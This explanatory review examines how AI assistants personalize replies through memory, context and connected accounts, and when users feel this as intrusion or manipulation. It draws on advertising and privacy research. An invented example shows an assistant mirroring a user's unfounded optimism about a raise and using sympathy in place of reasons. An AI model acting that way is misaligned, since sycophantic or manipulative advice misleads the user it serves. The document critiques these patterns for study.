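# When personalization in AI assistants is felt as intrusion or manipulation

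## How assistants come to know a person, and what intrusion and manipulation mean

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. In their early years, these products started nearly every conversation with no information about the user. Now they may address a user by name, bring up things from earlier chats and adopt the user's way of talking. Some users like this, but others find it creepy or suspect that somebody is trying to manipulate them.

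Personalization is when an assistant changes what it says, or how it says it, because of information it has or infers about one user. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), defines it in much the same way. A personal cue is a visible sign of personalization in a reply, such as the user's name, a remembered fact or the user's own way of speaking. Much personalization has no such cue. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may use a user's dietary preferences in a restaurant search, and the results need not mention them.

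How people feel about a personalized assistant doesn't always match how it affects their choices. A person may be disturbed by a remark that had no effect on her, or like one that changed what she did with her money.

### How personal information gets into a reply

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen (Loomba and Leong, 2026), points out that a model almost never gets to know a user by talking to her. Training fixes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and a chat does not alter them. Instead, the application around the model sends it a text, called the context, and the model produces its reply from that. Even within a conversation, the application sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one.

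Nearly everything an assistant appears to know about a particular person has to reach the model as part of the context. When a user sends a message, the application assembles that context in roughly this order: the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the model; whatever personal material the user's settings allow and the software selects as relevant; the conversation so far; and the new message. It then passes the whole text to the model, which generates the reply.

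ChatGPT draws personal material from five main sources, including account details, custom instructions and saved memories. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes getting ChatGPT to print the profile that accompanied his chats. It contained account details such as his account name, device, subscription plan, local hour and average message length. Custom instructions are text in which users describe themselves and how they want the assistant to answer. Saved memories are short entries that ChatGPT keeps in a list, such as a trip to Singapore in July. Users can ask for an entry, but ChatGPT also writes entries unasked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) detected no request behind 96% of the 2,050 entries they examined.

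Assistants can summarize past chats without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current system in June 2026, describes a background process that draws on many conversations and keeps the result up to date. For example, once a trip is over, the process updates a note about the upcoming trip to say that it has happened. Willison, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, concluded that the 2025 version put a detailed summary of this kind into the context at the start of every new chat.

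Connected accounts are the fifth source. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in a tire shop without knowing his minivan's tire size. Gemini suggested an all-weather set among the options, referring to family road trips it had found in Google Photos, and it pulled his license plate number from a picture. Woodward is the Google vice president in charge of the product, so his story is also an advertisement, but it shows that an assistant can draw on material far removed from the question. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same approach applied to banking. US subscribers can link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions and let ChatGPT store "financial memories", such as a debt to their parents.

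Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this limit by orders of magnitude. Google's solution is "context packing", in which software searches the connected apps for material relevant to the request and condenses it into the text the model works from. Google says Gemini first checks whether custom instructions, past chats or app data could help with the answer. Gemini may therefore use a stored fact in one reply but not in the next.

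An experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows how simple the basic mechanism of personalization can be. They had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, the researchers generated a summary of each person's sessions so far at the end of each day and added it to the next day's system prompt. For a second group, the system prompt included a profile of each person based on a long intake survey. The third group's chatbot received no personal information and started afresh each day. In the first two groups, the personalization consisted only of the summary or profile and some guidance on how to use it.

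### Why the source of a remark is hard to see

Once this material is in the context, it is all text, and an ordinary sentence in the reply doesn't show where its information came from. The same fact may also appear in several places. A user's home town could be in her custom instructions, a saved memory, the summary of her chats and a hotel receipt in her inbox.

Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The image came back with a large sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he is based. When he asked why it was there, ChatGPT said that the sign suited the setting in the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. Both reasons are plausible, but the explanation was a generated reply, not a log of what the software had done, so he could not tell from it which reason, if either, had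 affected the image.

The companies have since added ways for users to see what their assistants draw on. ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, although OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor" and that the memory summary leaves things out. Woodward promises that Gemini "will try to" explain what it used. Claude's use of old conversations is easier to check. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that a search of past chats appears as a visible step, with links to the originals. But *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five commercial assistants and found that the memory visible to users contained less than the assistants had stored. Deleting a ChatGPT chat also does not necessarily remove a saved memory that came from it.

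Many users also misunderstand how the system works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as one chat window. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training and so might reach strangers. A few came close to the truth, describing a process that picks out and summarizes points worth keeping, and many said they did not know. All 18 were in their late teens or twenties, so the interviews can't show how common each belief is. The first belief matters most for unease, because someone who thinks a closed chat is gone has no ready explanation when its contents turn up a month later.

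### What the assistant knows and how it talks

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) distinguish two kinds of personalization. Context-based personalization adapts the framing and emphasis of an answer to facts about the user, such as her job, circumstances or values. Style-based personalization adapts the manner of speaking to her personality or preferences while the content stays the same. To vary the two independently, the researchers had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI always used the same evidence to argue for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. Only the framing of the argument and the manner of speaking changed.

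In commercial assistants, personalization changes the recommendation itself. In OpenAI's demonstration of its finance feature, a user asks for a plan to save a little more. Both the plain and the personalized reply advise spending less and automating transfers, but the personalized one starts from a $110,000 salary and caps dining at $450 a month. In the *Dreaming* announcement, the assistant uses the camera equipment it remembers to choose which flash trigger to recommend. Experiments that vary only the framing can isolate a mechanism of influence, but they leave out much of what users get in return for their data.

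Personalization also differs from personality, which is the system's own voice and character, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* explains. A chatbot that is cheerful with everyone has a personality but hasn't personalized anything, even if a user thinks the cheerfulness is meant for her.

In an invented example, Ruth has $5,000 and asks an assistant which of two savings accounts to open. One gives easy access and pays 4.0% a year. The other locks the money up for a year and pays 4.5%, which is $25 more on her savings. In earlier chats she has talked about her divorce, used a lot of slang and said she is sure she will get a raise. Each of the assistant's four possible replies recommends the easy-access account, but in a different way.

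| Reply | Invented wording | Where the personal part could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The easy-access account. You can withdraw at any time, and you give up only $25 a year." | Nothing beyond the question |
| Name | "Ruth, the easy-access account. You can withdraw at any time, and you give up only $25 a year." | Account details, custom instructions or a saved memory |
| Memory | "The easy-access account. Your costs have been hard to predict since the divorce, so being able to withdraw is worth more than $25 a year." | A saved memory, a summary of past chats or her email |
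| Mirroring | "Easy-access, no contest. Grab your cash whenever, it's only 25 bucks. And that raise is totally coming, so you'll be stacking savings in no time." | A summary of past chats, or the way she typed the question |

The name gives Ruth no reason to prefer either account, but the divorce does. The third reply is context-based personalization because it gives the same advice but uses a fact about her to support it. It draws on memory, which is information an assistant stores from past conversations and gives to the model in later ones. An assistant that uses memory can also err by overlooking a relevant fact. Venkatachary lists among Gemini's known faults that it may miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner.

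The slang in the last reply is style-based personalization. The optimism is harder to classify. Both are mirroring, which means reflecting a user's wording, tone or opinions back to her, but "that raise is totally coming" is also a claim about the world, and the assistant has no evidence for it except Ruth's hopes. The reply already leans toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It would be a plain case if the assistant had told her to lock up the whole sum because the raise would cover any emergency.

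### Four reactions that studies run together

Suppose Ruth dislikes the reply about her divorce. Her reaction may be privacy concern, which is worry about who holds the information and where it goes next, whether to an advertiser, a hacker or a relative who shares the account. Or she may have no such worry and still find it odd that the assistant mentioned her divorce when she asked about interest rates. That reaction is perceived creepiness, the unease people report about a system whose knowledge or purpose seems unclear or out of place.

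Distrust means expecting the assistant to get things wrong or to act against her interest or without regard for it. Rahman and colleagues measure these two doubts separately, as performance trust and moral trust. Ruth may also believe that someone is manipulating her, and that the reply mentions the divorce to make her easier to persuade. This belief is about purpose, and it may be mistaken. It is also the most likely of the four to provoke reactance, the resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is under pressure. Ruth might open the fixed account just to avoid being steered.

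A person can have one of these reactions without the others. Ruth can find the remark creepy but think the advice is sound, or feel comfortable but doubt the arithmetic. If a survey's only question is whether a reply was "uncomfortable", researchers cannot tell from the answers which reaction people had.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separately measures two of the reactions, privacy concern and trust. In the experiment, 450 people watched an AI agent speak for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Some agents could use everything the participants had provided, including things they had said they did not want the others to know. Agents with no personal information produced less privacy concern than these agents did (an estimated difference of 2.07) and more trust (0.97). But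 the threat here was exposure to other people, which is a pure case of privacy concern, so the experiment is less informative about Ruth, who is alone with her assistant.

The same experiment illustrates the personalization-privacy paradox, in which the data that makes a service more useful also makes it feel more intrusive. The more an agent knows about a person, the more it can say on her behalf, but also the more it can reveal about her. The older "privacy paradox" is a different idea, that people say they value privacy and then give their data away. The personalization-privacy paradox doesn't depend on that inconsistency, because even a person who acts exactly on her stated values faces the trade-off.

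The 18 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed about assistants' memory faced a trade-off between usefulness and risk. They liked not having to retype the same background for a long assignment, but they feared leaks, profiling and unwanted persuasion. Some acted on these worries by withholding or disguising details, or by declining to use the feature. The paper uses "privacy paradox" for users who tolerate more leakage in return for more usefulness. This blurs the difference between a paradox and a trade-off, since accepting a risk in return for a benefit is not in itself inconsistent.

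### Persuasion, reliance and manipulation

We can't tell from any of the four reactions whether the reply persuaded Ruth. Rahman and colleagues define persuasive influence as a shift in a user's attitude or decision toward the position the AI advances. By this definition, the reply persuaded her if she leaned toward the fixed account before she asked and it shifted her toward the easy-access one, regardless of whether its argument was good or her new choice is better.

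Reliance means following an assistant's advice in a decision, which is different from saying one trusts it. Ruth could rely on the assistant without changing her mind, opening the account it names because she is tired and wants the job done. What people say about an adviser is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much. In another study they cite, reliance rose while trust stayed level.

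Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's own judgment. Accounts differ on whether it must be hidden. An attempt can fail, and a successful one can leave the person content. Ruth can judge the third reply by asking herself whether her costs really have been unpredictable and whether that is worth $25. If the reply had instead read "After the year you've had, you deserve an account that looks after you," the stored fact and the recommendation would be the same, but she would be given sympathy instead of a reason. Under the working definition, that version could count as manipulation, while the original could not.

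Researchers and critics explain the unease about such replies in three ways. Some argue that people object to knowledge they did not expect the assistant to have or bring up, rather than to personalization itself. Others argue that most users welcome personalization and the unease is small or passes with use. A third group argues that names, memories and mirroring are manipulative in themselves, because they create a sense of familiarity that influences people without giving them a reason.

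## The view that people object to unexpected knowledge, and its evidence from advertising

Some researchers argue that personalized messages make people uneasy when the sender knows something they did not expect it to know, or uses a fact in a way they did not expect. On this view, people do not object to personalization itself. For example, a guest who asked a hotel for a quiet room last year will probably be pleased if it gives her one when she returns. If a hotel she has never visited gives her a quiet room because of that request, she will wonder how it knew.

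Researchers can test this idea by keeping a message the same and changing only how the sender got its information. If people disliked personalization itself, they would react the same way each time. Most of the tests concern advertising, where firms have tailored messages to individuals for decades and responses are easy to measure by clicks.

### Why unexpected knowledge might bother people

According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should follow the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. Those norms cover what the information is, whom it concerns, who passes it to whom and on what terms. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist, but not with her employer. Under this theory, someone can misuse information even if it isn't secret.

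Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, apply the theory to advertising, starting with the example of a woman who is trying to lose weight. She might happily tell two friends about it, yet mind if one of them told the other, or if a friend guessed it and said so. Either way, the friend knows only what she might have told him herself. Kim and colleagues argue that people bring these rules online because they have no better guide to what firms should do with their data.

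Reactance theory, developed by the psychologist Jack Brehm in the 1960s, treats resistance to pressure as an attempt to win back a threatened freedom. According to *Unraveling the personalization paradox* (Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues, 2015), a very personal ad could provoke this resistance by showing people that a firm is watching them closely, which threatens their freedom to go unobserved. Ignoring the ad is a way to resist. But reactance is a response to discomfort and doesn't explain what caused it. The paper suggests that the cause is a feeling of vulnerability. People regard their data as their own, and they feel a loss of control when they discover that a firm has taken it without asking.

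People may also object to unexpected knowledge because it makes them suspicious of the advertiser's motives. *Online Display Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) draws on earlier marketing research into how people react when they notice a sales tactic. If something makes them ask why the advertiser chose it, they may conclude that the advertiser is trying to manipulate them, and then think less of the product. Unexpected knowledge is likely to prompt that question. Someone who gets a loan offer the day after mentioning a car to a friend will ask how the lender knew, and then what else the lender is doing.

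One of these explanations can apply without the others. Ruth might feel that her divorce had no place in a conversation about savings accounts, even if the assistant left the choice of account to her. That would breach contextual integrity without causing reactance. She would have to feel pushed toward one account to experience reactance, and she would infer a hidden motive only if she suspected that someone gained from her choice.

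### Surveys, emails and banner ads

Awad and Krishnan (2006), in *The personalization privacy paradox*, surveyed more than 400 online consumers. Those who most wanted firms to be open about the information they held were less willing to let firms profile them. Awad and Krishnan advised firms facing this dilemma to serve the willing customers and accept that a "privacy sensitive minority" would stay away. Their survey shows that people differ in how they weigh privacy against personalization, but finding out why the same person welcomes one personalized message and resents another takes an experiment.

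Tiffany Barnett White, a marketing professor at the University of Illinois, led one such study of marketing emails in 2008. Her team gave students messages with varying amounts of personal data, from a name and home town to tastes in reading or cooking. The highly personal messages provoked reactance and made people less willing to click when the firm did not explain how the offer fitted them. "People bristle at personalization just for the sake of personalization," White told the University of Illinois News Bureau. Chief Marketer's *The legend of how because ruined a mailing* gives the example of an email that addressed the reader as an action movie fan and invited her to join others in San Francisco. Greeting the reader by name, however, improved the response.

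White's team found the effect mainly among people who expected the service to be of little use to them. Those who found it useful were less likely to resist a very personal message, so an explanation mattered less to them. This fits the view only in part, because an explanation gives a reason for using the data but doesn't change how the firm got them. The study is therefore better evidence about unexpected use than about unexpected knowledge. It also suggests that people will accept a lot of familiarity if they get something in return.

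Goldfarb and Tucker worked on a much larger scale, studying 2,892 web advertising campaigns. In each campaign, a server randomly showed the ad to some visitors to a website and withheld it from others. A survey then asked both groups how likely they were to buy the product, and about 20% of all respondents chose "very likely". Seeing a plain banner once raised that share by 0.47 percentage points. An ad that matched the subject of the page, such as a cruise ad on a travel site, raised it by 1.41 points. An obtrusive ad, such as a pop-up or a video that started by itself, raised it by 1.02 points. An ad with both features would have raised the share by 1.96 points if the two advantages had added up, but the actual increase was 0.72. Goldfarb and Tucker conclude that ads with both features work no better than plain banners.

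Poor memory doesn't seem to be the reason, since Goldfarb and Tucker found no significant drop in recall of these ads. Privacy concerns may be, since the penalty for making an ad both well matched and obtrusive was 2.14 points among people who refused to state their income, against 1.01 among everyone else. The penalty was 7.88 points for over-the-counter medicines and 1.68 for packaged food. Goldfarb and Tucker interpret this to mean that people tolerate a well-matched ad as useful information until its obtrusiveness draws attention to the tactic, which makes those who guard their privacy suspect manipulation.

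However, the advertisers could match an ad to a page without knowing anything about the viewer. Somebody reading a travel site may have thought the cruise company had been following her, but the survey didn't ask about that, or about whether people felt manipulated. *When Is Less More, and How Much More?*, a commentary by other researchers published alongside the paper, described the evidence for privacy concerns as preliminary. The campaigns do show that the same kind of matching can help an advertiser when it is discreet and stop helping when it is conspicuous.

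### The same ad from a different source

Aguirre and colleagues tested people's awareness more directly. They asked 120 people to read two newspaper articles, supposedly to test comprehension. At the end of one article, some participants read that Facebook users knew the site used their data to personalize ads, and the others read that users did not know. The participants then imagined asking a friend about car loans in a Facebook message, and saw an ad that was either closely or loosely related to the message.

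People who had read that users knew were much more interested in clicking on the closely related ad (4.38 on a seven-point scale) than on the looser one (2.67). Among people who had read that users did not know, interest in the two ads was about equal (3.16 and 2.94), but the closely related ad made them feel more vulnerable (4.62, against 3.66 for the looser ad). Secrecy therefore removed the benefit of personalization, but it didn't make the closely related ad less attractive than the looser one.

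Some real Facebook ads that the same team ran in the Netherlands are harder to reconcile with the view. For a financial services brand, 0.017% of the views of a general ad led to a click. The rate was 0.077% for an ad aimed at people who had indicated an interest in the subject, but only 0.032% for a version whose content also reflected their age, gender and location. The rates for dog food ads also rose and then fell, from 0.047% to 0.064% and then 0.033%. Many users would have given Facebook these details themselves, so the details can hardly have surprised them, though they may not have expected an advertiser to have them. The details may also have added nothing useful, as in White's emails, or the third ad may just have been worse. Because the versions differed in wording as well as in personal content, the click rates can't show which explanation is right.

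To find out what people expect, Kim and colleagues first asked 149 people to rate 30 ways in which Facebook might choose ads for them. Two distinctions accounted for much of the pattern in the answers. People were more willing to accept the use of information from the site they were on than information from elsewhere (4.58 against 3.05 out of 7). They also preferred that a firm use what they had stated about themselves rather than what it had inferred (4.08 against 3.11).

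The researchers then tested whether these expectations predicted reactions to an ad. In one experiment, 449 people browsed a list of ten films, either inside the survey or on an outside page, and then saw an ad for an invented online bookstore. Some saw a note beside the ad that it was based on their clicks on "our website" or on "a third-party website". A separate group had judged that ads based on either source would suit them equally well, so a difference in expected accuracy is unlikely to explain the results. In another experiment, 348 people filled in a short profile and saw an ad for an online art gallery, with a note that it used either information they had given or information the firm had inferred.

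*Technically feasible, ethically questionable?* (Krause and Groeppel-Klein, 2026) examines ads that draw on a more alarming source, private conversations picked up by a nearby phone. This is called "digital eavesdropping" (DE). Whether advertisers do this is disputed, and the head of Instagram publicly denied in 2025 that his company listens. But many people believe it happens. In a survey the paper cites, 78% of American respondents reported seeing ads related to their conversations. The paper compares DE with retargeting, in which ads draw on what a person has done online.

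In the first experiment, people read a story about a friend who recommends a medication, either in a chat message or out loud with a phone on the table. An ad for the medication then appears. In the second, people watched a video of a message exchange in which someone describes getting an ad for a dating app after mentioning the app to a friend, either in writing or in speech. In the third, which took place in a laboratory, the experimenter asked people to help choose a cooling fan for the room. Some chose on a tablet and others answered aloud. An ad for the chosen type of fan later appeared on the tablet, on the front page of an online newspaper.

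| Experiment | Source that people could more easily expect or trace | Other source | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, bookstore | Clicks on the same site: 3.56 | Clicks on another site: 2.83 | Interest in the shop, 1 to 7 |
| Kim and colleagues, art gallery | Facts the person stated: 3.10 | Facts the firm inferred: 2.52 | Interest in the shop, 1 to 7 |
| Krause and Groeppel-Klein, medication | Written message: 44% | Spoken words: 36% | Stated likelihood of buying |
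| Krause and Groeppel-Klein, dating app | Written message: 3.26 | Spoken words: 4.20 | Creepiness, 1 to 7 |
| Krause and Groeppel-Klein, cooling fan | Choice on a tablet: 38% | Spoken words: 21% | Share who clicked through (difference not statistically significant) |

Every comparison goes in the direction the view implies. The results from Kim and colleagues are more useful for understanding ordinary personalization, because people often see ads that follow them from site to site, but most will never know whether a phone has listened to them. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in interest to a greater concern for privacy relative to personalization. That explanation is less certain than the drop itself, because they report the same estimate and standard error for the link in three separate studies, which looks like a reporting error.

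In the written version of the dating app experiment, the person had mentioned the app in a private chat and stressed that the matter was confidential, so the ad wasn't retargeting in the usual sense. An advertiser that read those messages would also be breaking a confidence. People still found the spoken version creepier. One possible reason is that they already assume firms can see what they type, so a typed message at least gives them an explanation for the ad.

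In the laboratory, participants who spoke their choices aloud found the ad about as creepy (2.70) as those who made them on the tablet (2.60). Among those who spoke aloud, participants who thought the device had listened to them rated the ad 3.50 for creepiness, and those who did not rated it 2.02. Krause and Groeppel-Klein conclude that people have to recognize the eavesdropping before they feel creeped out by it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not control who noticed, and naturally suspicious participants may have been quicker both to suspect the tablet and to feel uneasy. If the conclusion is right, a lack of complaints is not evidence that people would accept a practice, because a firm can also avoid complaints by hiding it.

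### How researchers measure creepiness

Krause and Groeppel-Klein use the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS), which the psychologists Langer and König published in 2018. In the version used here, people rate ten statements about a situation on a seven-point scale. Some statements concern unease, such as "I felt uneasy during the situation". Others concern ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about how to interpret the situation and respond to it. Krause and Groeppel-Klein combine all ten ratings into one score.

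The scale measures something narrower than general discomfort, which a poorly designed website can also cause. It also differs from measures of privacy concern, in which people judge a practice they can identify, such as a firm selling their address.

A combined score can hide which part of the feeling changed. Two people may both score 4, one because she is upset by something she fully understands and the other because she is only puzzled. An explanation might reassure the puzzled person, but the upset one would want the firm to stop.

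Other studies use different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Aguirre and colleagues asked how exposed, unprotected, susceptible, unsafe and vulnerable an ad made people feel. In a small follow-up with 39 people, a closely related ad raised these feelings but not privacy concern, which suggests that the two are distinct. This evidence is weak, because the result barely reached significance on a lenient test. Kim and colleagues used a single question about whether privacy or personalization mattered more, so people who cared a great deal about both could not say so.

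### Accuracy and disclosure

Krause and Groeppel-Klein also varied how closely an ad based on an overheard conversation matched what was said. In one experiment, 252 people imagined telling a friend in a café that they wanted a red leather sofa, a gray armchair or a white desk for a new apartment. They then imagined seeing an ad for the red leather sofa. The closer the match, the creepier they found the ad and the less they liked it. The results were broadly the same with a well-known retailer and with technical products.

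Because every ad in these experiments came from eavesdropping, the experiments can't show whether people also dislike accurate personalization when its source is acceptable. Aguirre and colleagues' car loan experiment fills part of this gap, since a closer match made the ad more attractive if people believed that users knew about the data collection. The two results are consistent if accuracy mainly makes a hidden source harder to overlook. For example, it is easier to dismiss an ad for a desk as a coincidence than an ad for the exact sofa someone discussed an hour ago.

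Disclosure has a similar double effect. In their last experiment, Krause and Groeppel-Klein gave 480 people another café story, about kitchen equipment, and showed some of them an infographic on how phones can listen to conversations and tailor ads. Those who saw the infographic found the ad creepier. Finding it creepier was associated with a lower opinion of the ad, which in turn was associated with fewer clicks. In an exploratory analysis, however, creepiness did not have the same deterrent effect on clicking among people who found the ad highly practical.

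Kim and colleagues got the opposite result on two real websites where members of loyalty programs spend their points. On one, with 9,079 users, changing the title above some suggested products from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the click rate from about 9% to 10%. On the other, with 1,862 users, a title that referred to what customers had shared with the company raised the click rate from 8% to 12%. Spending on the recommended products rose on the first site but not on the second.

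The view can account for both results. Disclosing a source people accept does no harm and may reassure them, while disclosing one they reject gives them a reason to object. Trust seems to matter too. When more than 400 Facebook users looked up why they had received an ad, those shown more acceptable reasons were more interested in the product, but only if they trusted Facebook at least moderately. In the bookstore and art gallery experiments, where people had no particular reason to trust the site, an acceptable explanation did no better than no explanation.

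The infographic result doesn't fit well with another part of the theory, Krause and Groeppel-Klein's argument that eavesdropping is creepy because people can't tell where the data came from. If that were the only reason, an explanation should have made the ad less creepy, and it didn't. Perhaps many readers hadn't thought of eavesdropping until the infographic suggested it. Or they may have been less puzzled but more upset, because they now knew that someone had broken a norm. Contextual integrity fits the second possibility better than an account based on ambiguity does, but the combined creepiness score can't be used to tell which possibility is right.

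Aguirre and colleagues also found a hint that the effect of disclosure may change over time. In January 2013, the Dutch government began enforcing a law requiring websites to tell visitors about cookies, the small files that sites use to track them, and ask for permission. Clicks on one financial company's personalized ads fell by 11% at first, but had recovered after nine weeks and then rose above their earlier level. This was a single campaign with no comparison group, so something other than the law may have caused the recovery.

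### From advertisers to assistants

An ad usually comes from a stranger who wants to sell something, whereas a person who uses an assistant is asking for help and has often told it the facts herself. By the standards Kim and colleagues found, a remembered chat should be among the least objectionable sources, because the user stated the information within the same service. If the view is right, assistants should cause less unease than ads when they repeat what a user told them, and more when they bring in inferences or material from elsewhere. Gemini, for example, found a license plate number in a Google executive's photo library. He was happy with it, but a user who had forgotten connecting her photos might react more like someone who had just seen the sofa ad.

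The two distinctions leave out purpose, which may be the main difficulty with assistants. Ruth told the assistant about her divorce, but she may have been looking for comfort and may not have thought of it as financial information. Elsewhere in her life, she discusses the divorce with a friend and her savings with her bank, which keeps the two settings apart. An assistant takes the place of both, so information can move from one setting to the other without reaching anyone new. The norms for this are not settled. Ruth might find the remark out of place, or expect any competent adviser who knew about the divorce to take it into account.

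The view can explain any result if researchers decide what was unexpected only after seeing who complained. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people about acceptable sources before testing ads on others. To test the view fairly with assistants, researchers would first ask people which remembered facts they expect an assistant to use in which conversations, then check whether the answers predict unease. They would also have to allow for users who think an assistant forgets closed chats, because even what these users told it themselves could count as unexpected knowledge.

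White's study of emails suggests that wording also matters. Very personal emails were more acceptable when they justified using the personal information, and the reply to Ruth similarly gave a reason for mentioning her divorce. If the assistant had mentioned the divorce and then named an account without saying why, the reply would have been closer to the message for the action movie fan. People in the study who wanted the service were also less likely to resist, so users may resist less when an assistant is useful to them.

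Motive is harder to carry over from advertising to assistants. People know that an advertiser wants their money, but they may see an assistant as working for them and so be slower to look for a hidden purpose. They could then feel more comfortable without being any safer. The difference shrinks once an assistant delivers ads. *Reducing Reactance to Ads by Voice Assistants* reports an experiment in which 405 people used a voice assistant app built for the study. Letting them customize the ads reduced reactance. The messages were still sales pitches, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when an assistant uses personal knowledge in advice they asked for.

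Finally, an ad is easier to refuse than an assistant's reply. A person loses almost nothing by ignoring an ad, so even mild unease can stop her from clicking, whereas ignoring an assistant's reply means giving up the help she came for. Ruth could find the mention of her divorce just as creepy as an ad based on eavesdropping and still open the account, because she needs somewhere to put her $5,000.

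## The view that personalization is welcome and the unease small or passing

If the mention of her divorce unsettles Ruth but she keeps using the assistant, she may have decided that the help is worth the discomfort. On this view, people weigh what they gain from personalization against what they might lose, and most accept it. If something bothers them at first, they soon get used to it.

Researchers call this kind of weighing the "privacy calculus". Ruth gets advice that takes her unpredictable costs into account, and in return a company holds a sensitive fact about her and she feels a moment of discomfort. The trade can be a good one even if she dislikes the remark. Some evidence from advertising fits this view. People who found the offers in White's emails useful were less likely to resist them, and clicks on the Dutch financial company's ads recovered within nine weeks of the cookie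 law.

### What people want, and at what price

For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025 about 60 questions that someone might put to a chatbot. Each person saw 20 questions and ticked the ones they wanted the chatbot to answer using what it knew or had inferred about them. For dinner ideas, 66% wanted this, as did 63% when preparing for a job interview, but only 21% wanted it for help with Python code.

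Few people rejected personalization outright. Asked to write instructions telling a chatbot when to personalize, only 7 of the 1,200 told it never to, while 34 told it always to. More than half said they would switch on each of four kinds of personalization, including one based on past chats and one based on whatever the company knew about them. Usefulness was the most common reason in favor and privacy the most common reason against, as the privacy calculus predicts.

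But people wanted personalization less than half the time in eight of the eleven subject areas, including health (41%) and relationships (49%). This also fits the view that people object to information being used in the wrong context, since the same person may want a chatbot to use what it knows for one question but not another. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, a later version of the paper, describes a sharper conflict. Black people and women were keener than white people and men on answers that took their race or gender into account, but they also worried more about stereotypes.

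*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) found that benefit and risk both mattered to 1,343 people in seven countries who use AI for emotional support. Those who thought the AI adapted to them tended to trust it more, as did those who thought it kept their conversations private. However, the survey took place only once, and this analysis left out people who did not use AI for support, probably including many who find it most intrusive.

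Wang and colleagues also ran a field study in which 800 people put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 238 had entries in their saved memories, and the researchers invited them to share a copy. Some entries described health problems or illegal drug use, and some were about friends and their children. Of the people offered nothing extra, 21% agreed, compared with 44% of those offered $0.40.

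Wang and colleagues treat this as the privacy paradox, a gap between what people say and what they do. It could equally be that some people accept a low price for their information. The $0.40 offered was two minutes' pay at the study's rate of $12 an hour, and the information would go to researchers who had promised not to publish anything identifying. A good number of people were close to indifferent on those terms, but 56% of those offered the money still declined.

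*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested the calculus with real money. In a shopping game where 50 coins equaled a dollar, 610 people could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI personalize a basket worth 35. To use the AI, some had to give it their gender, age and income range, and others their attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing. The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would raise the price of a later purchase by 30 coins. In a comparison group, a lottery decided who paid the same surcharge.

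When people knew the chance of a leak was 30%, the expected loss was 9 coins, so the AI was still worth 6 coins more than the standard basket. About half chose the AI, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. They seem to have treated the leak as a cost like any other, as the privacy calculus implies. With about 100 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

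Other participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Of these, 56% used the AI when they faced the lottery, 42% when their preferences might leak and 34% when their demographic data might leak. Users of AI assistants are nearly always in this position, because no company tells them the odds that their data will leak. The experiment supports the idea that people weigh risks and benefits, but suggests that fewer accept the risk when they can't tell how large it is.

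### Five days of advice from a personalized chatbot

The most direct evidence that personalization causes little unease comes from a five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, published in September 2026. The trial compared chatbots with memory, a survey-based profile or no personal information. The survey covered personality, politics, health, money and recent events such as a divorce. Participants talked for 15 to 20 minutes a day about topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so any consistent difference between the groups should come from how the chatbot behaved.

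Most changes over the five days occurred in every group. People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and rated it more competent and useful. Personalization did not significantly speed up any of these changes. Ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's behavior was stayed level, with no difference between groups.

The table shows how the personalized groups differed from the group without personalization, in points on each scale. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated from the published results, and show which true differences are reasonably compatible with the data.

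| Measure | Memory group | Survey group |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, averaged over the five days | 0.03 (−0.23 to 0.28) | 0.06 (−0.20 to 0.32) |
| Self-reported disclosure over the whole study | 0.00 (−0.12 to 0.11) | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.07) |
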